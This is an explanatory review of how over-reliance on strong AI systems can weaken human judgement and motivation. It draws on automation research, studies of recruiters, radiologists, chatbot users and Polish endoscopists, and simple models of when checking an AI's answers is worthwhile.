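# Over-reliance on strong AI and the erosion of human judgement and motivation

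## What over-reliance means, and five ways it could weaken people

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means depending on an AI system more than one should, given its accuracy, the stakes and one's own need for the skill. Psychologists and engineers have studied the same problem in autopilots, alarms and other automation since the 1980s. The worry is that over-reliance could weaken people's judgement, which is their ability to form and test their own assessments, and their motivation, which is their willingness to start a task, persist with it and care about the result.

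An accident at sea shows fairly clearly how over-reliance differs from sensible delegation. On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. The officers on watch thought they were about 17 miles away from it. They were navigating by GPS, which in open water fixes a ship's position far better than an officer with a chart can. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) traces the error to an antenna cable that came loose 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning (estimating position from speed and heading), the autopilot could not detect the switch, and nothing corrected for wind and current after that.

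It was sensible to let GPS navigate, but the officers needed to check it near land, where an error could wreck the ship and a check took moments. The second officer did not see a buoy he expected, but told the master he had. Lookouts reported tower lights, then a flashing red light, then blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing. He also did not consult a second radio-navigation system, which he knew was accurate in that area. The National Transportation Safety Board put the officers' "overreliance" first in its statement of probable cause, but it also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment. The second officer had learned the system from manuals and from watching colleagues in routine conditions, so he had probably seen very few malfunctions.

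*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as behaviour rather than a feeling. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) similarly distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude towards a system. An operator may trust an automated system but not rely on it because he has no time to switch it on. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

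That standard is awkward to apply to a superhuman system, one that performs a given task better than the best people but may still fail on particular cases. Suppose a system gets 95 diagnoses in 100 right. A doctor overrules it ten times, catching two of its five errors but replacing eight correct answers with wrong ones. Together they get 89 right, fewer than if she had accepted every answer. Something like this seems to happen in practice. epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with a model improved results where the people were better than the model and worsened them where the model was better. Whether accepting answers unchecked is over-reliance therefore depends on whether the person's checks can catch errors and how much harm an uncaught error would do.

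AI systems now raise this problem well outside the laboratory. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that answer almost any query at once, from coding to tutoring, and rarely refuse. In August 2026 the trade magazine Medical Economics reported that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians who reviewed 302 of them, though the model may not outperform the best physicians.

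Reliance on an accurate tool can still be over-reliance, because a person may need the skill for other reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that slower mental arithmetic is not a very troubling effect of calculators, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models are different because they are not yet reliably correct across the tasks people give them, and because the skills at stake, such as critical reasoning and writing, are used in many other tasks, including evaluating what a model has written. Improvements in the models weaken only the first of these arguments.

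### The five effects

First, a person who works with a strong system may check its answers less. Because they trust the system, they may follow a wrong suggestion or miss a problem it did not flag. These errors are called automation bias, and they can happen without any loss of skill. The second officer of the Royal Majesty, for example, could have found his position if he had looked.

Over-reliance can also cause deskilling, the decline, through lack of practice, of a skill a person once had. Deskilling usually follows from cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work such as remembering, calculating or reasoning to a tool. Offloading is often worthwhile, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it can improve performance and save effort while the user keeps control of evaluating the result. But repeated offloading is risky because it can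 reinforce itself. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which delegating a task leaves fewer chances to practise it, the skill fades, doing the task oneself becomes slower or less accurate, and delegating the next one becomes even more attractive. This cycle occurs only if the skill fades with disuse, and some skills fade faster than others.

A novice who relies on AI may never acquire the skill it replaces. For example, a programmer who has had a coding assistant since her first week may never learn to find a bug unaided. She is also less able to notice the gap than an expert who is out of practice, because she has no earlier level of her own to compare with.

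After using an assistant that solves everything immediately, people may also become less persistent, meaning less likely to keep working on a hard problem when they are free to give up. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers and takes away the experience of working through difficulties on their own. If so, people might give up on problems they are able to solve.

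The last effect is the loss of a reason to take part at all. It mostly affects intrinsic motivation, which is the drive to do something because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Someone who composes, proves theorems or plays a board game partly to be among the best may no longer see the point once a machine is better. The retirement of the Go champion Lee Sedol is an example of this effect rather than of reliance, because he did not depend on AI when he played.

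People have to use an AI system before it can lead them to check less, lose a skill, fail to acquire one or try less hard. But they can lose the reason to take part just because the system exists and is better than they are. A school or hospital can therefore address the first four effects by restricting the use of AI or redesigning it, but these measures cannot do much for someone discouraged by the existence of a better machine.

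### How researchers measure them

Performance with a system can improve while unaided performance (how well a person does the task without the system) gets worse. Liu and colleagues gave one group of adults 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all 15 alone. The group with AI did better on the first 12 problems but worse on the last three, which were the only ones that measured what its members could do unaided.

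Even unaided accuracy doesn't fully measure how well a person can catch an AI's mistakes, because it doesn't show whether they are right in the cases the AI gets wrong. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* gives an example in which two histories of learning both end in 68% unaided accuracy but cover different shares of the AI's failures. At the same accuracy, a person adds much more as a checker if they are right where the AI goes wrong than if they are right mainly where the AI is also right.

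The share of advice that people accept measures how much they rely on it, but not whether that reliance is appropriate. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds that researchers have not always kept the two separate. One way to measure automation bias is to plant errors in the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. To measure persistence, Liu and colleagues counted how often people pressed a "skip" button when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

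The design of a study matters as much as the measure. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the AI at random, so the groups should be alike in every other respect and the AI probably caused any later difference between them. A before-and-after comparison, for example in a hospital that has introduced an AI tool, cannot easily separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. Surveys are even weaker evidence of cause. If heavy users of AI score lower on reasoning, the AI may have weakened their reasoning, or people who dislike reasoning may use more AI. Liu and colleagues describe most of the earlier evidence on deskilling as correlational or limited to small samples.

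Trials are limited because they tend to be short. One took about 13 minutes, while a skill built over ten years may take years to fade. Researchers also can't randomly assign people to a world without superhuman machines, so evidence on whether people lose a reason to take part has to come mostly from what people did and said after such machines arrived.

To compare results across studies, researchers use an effect size, most often Cohen's d. It divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In the fraction experiment the AI group solved on average 0.57 of the final problems and the control group 0.74, a difference of −0.17. The standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34 pool to about 0.38. So

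d = −0.17 / 0.38 ≈ −0.45.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of this size would mean that about two thirds of the control group scored above the AI group's average.

This figure is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and participants with AI could meet the second requirement by copying its answers. They kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members and the AI group lost few. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they screened participants with an unaided pretest instead. The effect on solving remained but shrank to d = −0.20.

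### Where the worry comes from

Researchers studying automation had reached several of these ideas before language models existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the practice they need for when they must take over. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that researchers still use. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is the decision of designers and managers to automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. By these definitions, the officers on the bridge of the Royal Majesty misused its automation, and the people who designed the bridge and prepared the officers committed something close to abuse.

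Warnings against over-reliance can cause disuse, and a person who learns only to distrust AI has not learned to rely on it appropriately. Parasuraman and Riley say that common causes of disuse are false alarms and designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds on 1% of flights without the fault. The crew will hear about ten false alarms for every true one, and may reasonably stop listening. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

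The idea of enfeeblement came later, from writers on the long-term risks of AI. Enfeeblement is a society's loss of the ability to manage without AI or to direct it. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, credits the term to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pictured people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) classified human enfeeblement as an AI risk that could arise if systems took on so many mental and physical tasks that human capabilities began to atrophy.

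*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement among eight "speculative" hazards that could help to permanently curtail humanity's potential. The paper adds an economic step, in which AI makes more and more work faster and cheaper, organisations cede control to it to keep up, displaced people find it hard to return to their industries, and humans eventually have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a process of countless small decisions to delegate, each rational for the person who makes it. These arguments explain how enfeeblement could spread through a society, but they do not measure it, and an experiment with fractions cannot confirm them.

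Russell worries chiefly about losing the knowledge needed to maintain a civilisation. Rousse disagrees about what would be lost and worries instead about the capacity to care, by which he means a set of skills that people must practise, such as putting a vague concern into words or committing to a project without guarantees. Someone who lets an AI draft every position she takes may stop working out what she thinks. The argument is philosophical and is not backed by data, but it brings motivation into a discussion that had mostly been about competence.

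## Accepting a strong system's answers without checking them

Checking an answer takes time and attention, and the more accurate a system is, the less often a check finds an error. People who check less as a system improves may therefore be behaving sensibly. A check is worth making when

e × d × L > c,

where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the person would catch, L is the loss from a missed error and c is the cost of a check. The left-hand side is the average loss that one check prevents.

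Suppose a missed error costs $100, a check costs $2, and the person checking catches half of the errors. Checking is worthwhile if the system's error rate is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If the system errs 5% of the time, each check prevents an average loss of $2.50, so she should check. If she loses practice and catches only a fifth of the errors, the threshold rises to 2 / (0.2 × 100), or 10%. A check on the same system now prevents an average loss of only $1, so she stops checking, and the share of all answers that are wrong and get past her doubles from 2.5% to 5%.

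Making a system more accurate can increase the number of errors that get past the person using it. Suppose she catches half of the errors when she checks, and checking is worth the effort when 5% of the answers are wrong but not when 3% are. If developers cut the error rate from 5% to 3%, she stops checking, and the share of wrong answers she passes on rises from 2.5% to 3%. She is better off overall because she saves the effort of checking, but the people who receive the answers are slightly worse off.

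### When not checking is over-reliance

A person can reasonably accept a machine translation of a menu without checking it, because little depends on it. Not checking becomes over-reliance when the person underestimates how likely the system is to be wrong, or when someone else would bear the loss from an error.

Users can easily underestimate a system's error rate. If it errs 5% of the time, a user has a 36% chance of seeing 20 correct answers in a row (0.95 to the power of 20). Someone who has stopped checking also misses most of the errors that would have changed her mind. The error rate is also an average, so a system that makes few errors overall may make many on unusual cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, mentions an AI pathology assistant that improved overall performance but led its users to follow wrong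 suggestions on hard cases.

How the loss is divided matters just as much. If the worker bears only 20 of the 100, checking the system with a 5% error rate saves her 0.5 on average and costs her 2. She will skip the check, even though it is worth making once the patient's or customer's share of the loss is included.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this tension formally. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives a signal, which the recruiter uses to work out the probability that the candidate is good. He can also examine the candidate himself, which takes effort C and always gives the right answer. A right decision is worth 1 to him, so he gains from examining only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. This is the checking rule with d = 1 and L = 1, except that e is now the chance of an error on this particular candidate. A more precise AI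 moves more of the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates.

Suppose half of the candidates are good and C is 0.2. By Dell'Acqua's formulas, a recruiter whose AI is right 65% of the time on its own skips 10% of candidates and gets 1.4% of all decisions wrong. With an AI that is right 82% of the time, he skips 61% and gets 4.3% wrong. Errors fall again only when the AI becomes very good, to 2.2% with one that is right 94% of the time. The model depends heavily on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong. Dell'Acqua argues that if effort only improves his accuracy, better AI still leads to worse decisions over some range, but a useless AI no longer does as well as a perfect one.

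### Experiments with recruiters and radiologists

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability, which he could verify because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. He randomly assigned the recruiters an AI that was almost always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. They knew what accuracy to expect, and had 12 practice applications with feedback before the 32 that counted.

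| AI assistance | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

These estimates adjust for differences between the recruiters. The experiment does not prove that better AI makes people careless, though writers often cite it as proof. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A difference appeared only on a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and it was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The clearest result is that recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, while those with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the worse AI seems to have made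 people more careful, and there is little sign that the better one made them less careful than they would have been alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", and he suspects that wording like this affected people more than the percentages did. He also points out that recruiters with the 85% system would have scored 85% if they had accepted all its answers, but they lost about 11 points by overruling it.

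Radiologists have shown a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced radiologists 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

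After ten correct suggestions in a row, the readers had little reason to expect that almost a third of the rest would be wrong, so they may well have underestimated e. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because every reading came with a suggestion and the study can't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

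*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable on their own, but 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. In terms of the rule, experience raises d. Experience did not fully protect the mammogram readers, though, and knowing about the AI's errors may not be enough either. The sonographers' review describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

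### Cognitive surrender

The same problem arises when people use chatbots to reason. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition or deliberation. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, the person still evaluates the result.

Three experiments with 1,372 people used seven questions from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on the others.

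In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. The 121 without AI got 45.8% right. Those with AI available got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% in the group without AI.

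The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups. That is still a large fall, given that people were free to ignore the chatbot.

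Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. Those who followed a wrong answer may not have checked it, or their checks may have failed. When one experiment imposed a 30-second limit, the share of wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one fell to 6.2%. In that experiment, people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit as without it (72% against 75%), so the limit seems to have hurt mainly their ability to find the right answer themselves. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

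Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when a system is statistically better than the person. In their experiments it was usually a mistake, because the chatbot was wrong half the time, but participants did not know that. A present-day model would probably make far fewer errors on puzzles like these, which would make accepting its answers the better policy. The experiments therefore show how people treat a fluent answer of unknown quality, but are weaker evidence of how they treat a system they have good reason to trust. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' broader claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, which seems too much to conclude from seven puzzles.

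AI advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. If so, someone whose doubt would have led them to look further could instead accept a wrong answer from an AI.

### What workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. For each one, the workers said whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had made this more or less of an effort. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability at the task reported more. Workers also said their thinking had shifted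 from producing material to verifying it and fitting it to their needs. Their reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, a belief that it was not part of their job, and unfamiliarity with the subject.

These answers fit the checking rule fairly well. Confidence in the AI corresponds to a low estimate of e, while time pressure raises c and unfamiliarity lowers d. Microsoft Research, where most of the survey's researchers work, adds that people may review outputs less critically when they see a task as low-stakes, as expected when L is low.

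The survey cannot show whether any of this was over-reliance, because the researchers did not measure the quality of the work. A worker who trusted the AI and checked little may have been right to. The survey also cannot show that confidence causes people to check less. Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe their own thinking, and they note that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have judged it carefully first. Workers also cannot report wrong answers they accepted without noticing, which are the errors that matter most here.

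### When people reject good advice

People can also rely on algorithms too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when people would do better to use it. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks. The two results are compatible if people trust algorithms at first and then react too strongly when they see one fail.

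In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the almost perfect AI rejected its advice too often. They knew from their instructions that it was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they followed it only about 85% of the time, so nearly all of their departures from it must have been mistakes. The more experienced recruiters did worse with this AI than the less experienced ones. Real recruiters' efforts often end in the wrong answer, so the experiment also shows why one of Dell'Acqua's theorems does not carry over to them. The theorem holds that algorithm aversion improves decisions because it leads people to make an effort they would otherwise have skipped.

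In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it would have done much better by adopting its answers. With a real patient, however, a doctor has to decide what to ask and examine before there is a case to give the model.

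### What a human check adds when the system is better

Rejecting good advice is a cost that the simple rule omits. Let f be the share of correct answers that a person would wrongly overrule. A check then pays only when

(e × d − (1 − e) × f) × L > c.

If the person who catches half the errors of the system that errs 5% of the time also overrules 2% of its correct answers, her check prevents an average loss of only 0.6 instead of 2.5, which is less than its cost of 2. If she overrules more than about 2.6% of the correct answers, she increases the average loss even if her time is free. A more accurate system produces more correct answers that she could overrule, so f, the share she does overrule, has to be very small.

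Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found, according to epocrates' summary, that adding a person helped only where people were better than the AI to begin with. This is partly because someone who is better at a task than the AI can usually tell a bad suggestion from a good one. Someone who is worse at it has little basis for judging, and may overrule the AI when it is right and defer to it when it is wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, says that recent studies question whether people reading images and AI systems catch each other's errors.

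Less human checking can coincide with better results. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Sánchez, AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which can be a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless tumours. But it is far larger than any experiment on automation bias, and it tested a whole screening procedure in which radiologists still took part.

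A person who is less capable than the system can still be useful if she has information the system lacks. A recruiter may learn in conversation that a candidate's CV omits two years of relevant work. Dell'Acqua also gives the example of applicants who tailor their CVs to get past screening software. If many do this, the software's error rate may be much higher on current applicants than in past tests, and a person who reads the CVs may notice. Human checking is most valuable for errors like these, which the system is unlikely to catch. A general instruction to review every output does little to direct people towards them, and laws that require human oversight without specifying what the overseer should look for have the same weakness.

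### Remedies and their costs

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) called such measures "cognitive forcing". For example, a system can make users wait before they see the AI's output, or have them update that output interactively. Lee and colleagues report that these measures reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did.

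Forcing people to check a system's answers delays every case. If the system errs 5% of the time, 19 out of 20 delays hold up a correct answer. Forcing makes sense where people skip worthwhile checks because they underestimate the error rate or because someone else bears the loss. Where the error rate is too low for checking to be worth the effort, it only adds work. It also cannot help people who would not recognise the error however long they looked.

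A stricter version has people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps them in practice and gives them an answer to compare with the AI's, but the AI saves them no work because they still do the whole task every time. They also may not re-examine the case after seeing the AI's answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who first judged mammograms on their own and then reassessed them with AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. But when residents changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

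Shaw and Nave tested payment combined with feedback in their third experiment. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so seeing its errors did not make them reject its answers indiscriminately.

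Wrong advice still hurt the paid group, who got 64.2% of questions right without AI but only 45.5% when a wrong suggestion was available. Across all the questions with AI they averaged 63.3%, so a chatbot that was wrong half of the time no longer helped them. The experiment does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback would be hard to provide in most jobs, because an employer who knew the right answers would not need to ask for them. Employers could instead plant occasional test cases with known answers, although people may check more carefully if they suspect a test.

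General training seems less promising. Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Dell'Acqua suggests that organisations might deliberately use a less accurate AI to keep people alert. But the recruiters in his study gained at most one percentage point from this, and the more accurate AI working alone would have beaten both groups by about ten points.

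Concentrating checks on the answers most likely to be wrong may be more efficient. Suppose a system errs 5% of the time and marks a tenth of its answers as uncertain, and those answers contain half of its errors. The error rate is then 25% for the marked answers and 2.8% for the rest. With the original figures (L = 100, c = 2 and d = 0.5), only the marked answers are worth checking, which cuts the amount of checking by nine tenths. Checking the marked answers is worthwhile even for the person who has lost practice and catches only a fifth of the errors. Shaw and Nave recommend such uncertainty indicators but did not test them. The method works only if the system is more likely to mark wrong answers than right ones, and any errors in the unmarked answers would go unchecked.

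## Losing skills that are no longer practised

A person who checks a system's answers needs some of the skill that the system has taken over. If she stops using that skill, she will probably lose part of it, and how much depends on the kind of skill and the time since she last practised. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then not used it. Immediately after training, the loss was close to zero (d = −0.01). After more than a year, the average person scored 1.4 standard deviations lower (d = −1.4), which is below about 92% of newly trained people if scores follow a bell curve. People retained physical tasks better than cognitive ones, and tasks that depend on speed better than those that depend on accuracy.

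The figure for long gaps is less certain than the general pattern. Earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most with short intervals, according to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a later review of 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports.

When pilots stop flying, some of their skills can fade faster than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but had become significantly worse at mental work such as recalling procedures, tracking which steps remained and picturing where the aircraft was. This is probably because a well-learned movement needs no deliberate recall, whereas a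 pilot has to remember each step of a procedure at the right moment. US rules reflect this difference. When the paper was written, pilots could still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but could fly on instruments after a gap of only six months.

A pilot who returns after months on the ground knows he is rusty, but someone who works with a strong AI system every day gets no such warning, because the joint results stay good and nobody tests what she could do alone. She may even think she is practising. Of the 16 airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues studied, 11 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to keep their skills sharp. This probably falls short, because the flight director displays which control inputs to make, so the pilot does not have to work them out from the instruments. Lenharo (2026), in *Is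 AI ruining our skills?*, reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though their worry does not show that they have lost any.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes, explains why a rarely needed skill can still matter a great deal. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Because the machine does the routine work that would have kept operators in practice, they are out of practice when they have to handle the rare hard cases.

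Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who has spent a long time only monitoring a plant may perform like a beginner when she has to take over from the automation. She may overshoot when she changes a setting and have to correct the error, whereas an operator in practice would bring the output smoothly to its new level with a few actions. She will also struggle to interpret what she sees, because an odd reading could mean that the plant is faulty or that her last correction was clumsy. She usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

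Taking over in an emergency is also hard because even a skilled, well-practised operator has to act without a picture of what the plant is doing and what it will probably do next. Operators who control a plant by hand have this picture in mind, and some arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it.

Workers do not always accept automatic control. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Her paper supports its argument with examples and does not measure how much skill operators lost.

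### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live image. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

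The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the tool arrived with those from the roughly three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, so that doctors had time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

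| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the doctors did worse than before. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the doctors' unaided rate before the tool arrived, although chance could explain that difference.

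A single doctor could easily miss a decline of this size. At the old rate she would find adenomas in about 28 of 100 patients, but chance alone would often shift that number by four or five either way, so finding them in only 22 would look like a slightly bad spell. Nothing alerts her when she overlooks an adenoma, either.

It is unclear how much the decline would harm patients. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and they found six cancers before and eight after. The additional growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones, but the study is too small to rule out a change of up to about half in the detection rate for advanced adenomas.

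### Other explanations for the fall

Budzyń and colleagues' before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so other changes that winter could have caused the drop. The later group included more men and more sedated patients, which the researchers say would normally raise detection, but its patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. Adjusting for sex and age left the drop about as large, but the researchers could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was missing for 37% of patients. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation remains a possible explanation.

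The change in workload is harder to dismiss. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that tiredness or shorter examinations could explain the lower rate. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in colonoscopies to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They accept that the increase may have distorted the result. They had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which could have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

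The detection rate with AI gives some support to this objection. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. A similar rise here would have brought the rate with AI to about 36%, but it was 25.3%. Busier doctors or patients with fewer adenomas would have lowered detection in the second period both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working unaided. We cannot tell from the Polish figures which explanation is right.

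The fall was also very uneven. Among the five female endoscopists the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by ones closer to the average.

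Budzyń and colleagues deliberately chose a short study period, and argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. But if skills built over 28 years are that stable, it is hard to see how a lack of practice could remove a fifth of the doctors' detections in three months. The doctors also kept practising. They did at least 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, a drop of less than a fifth from the first.

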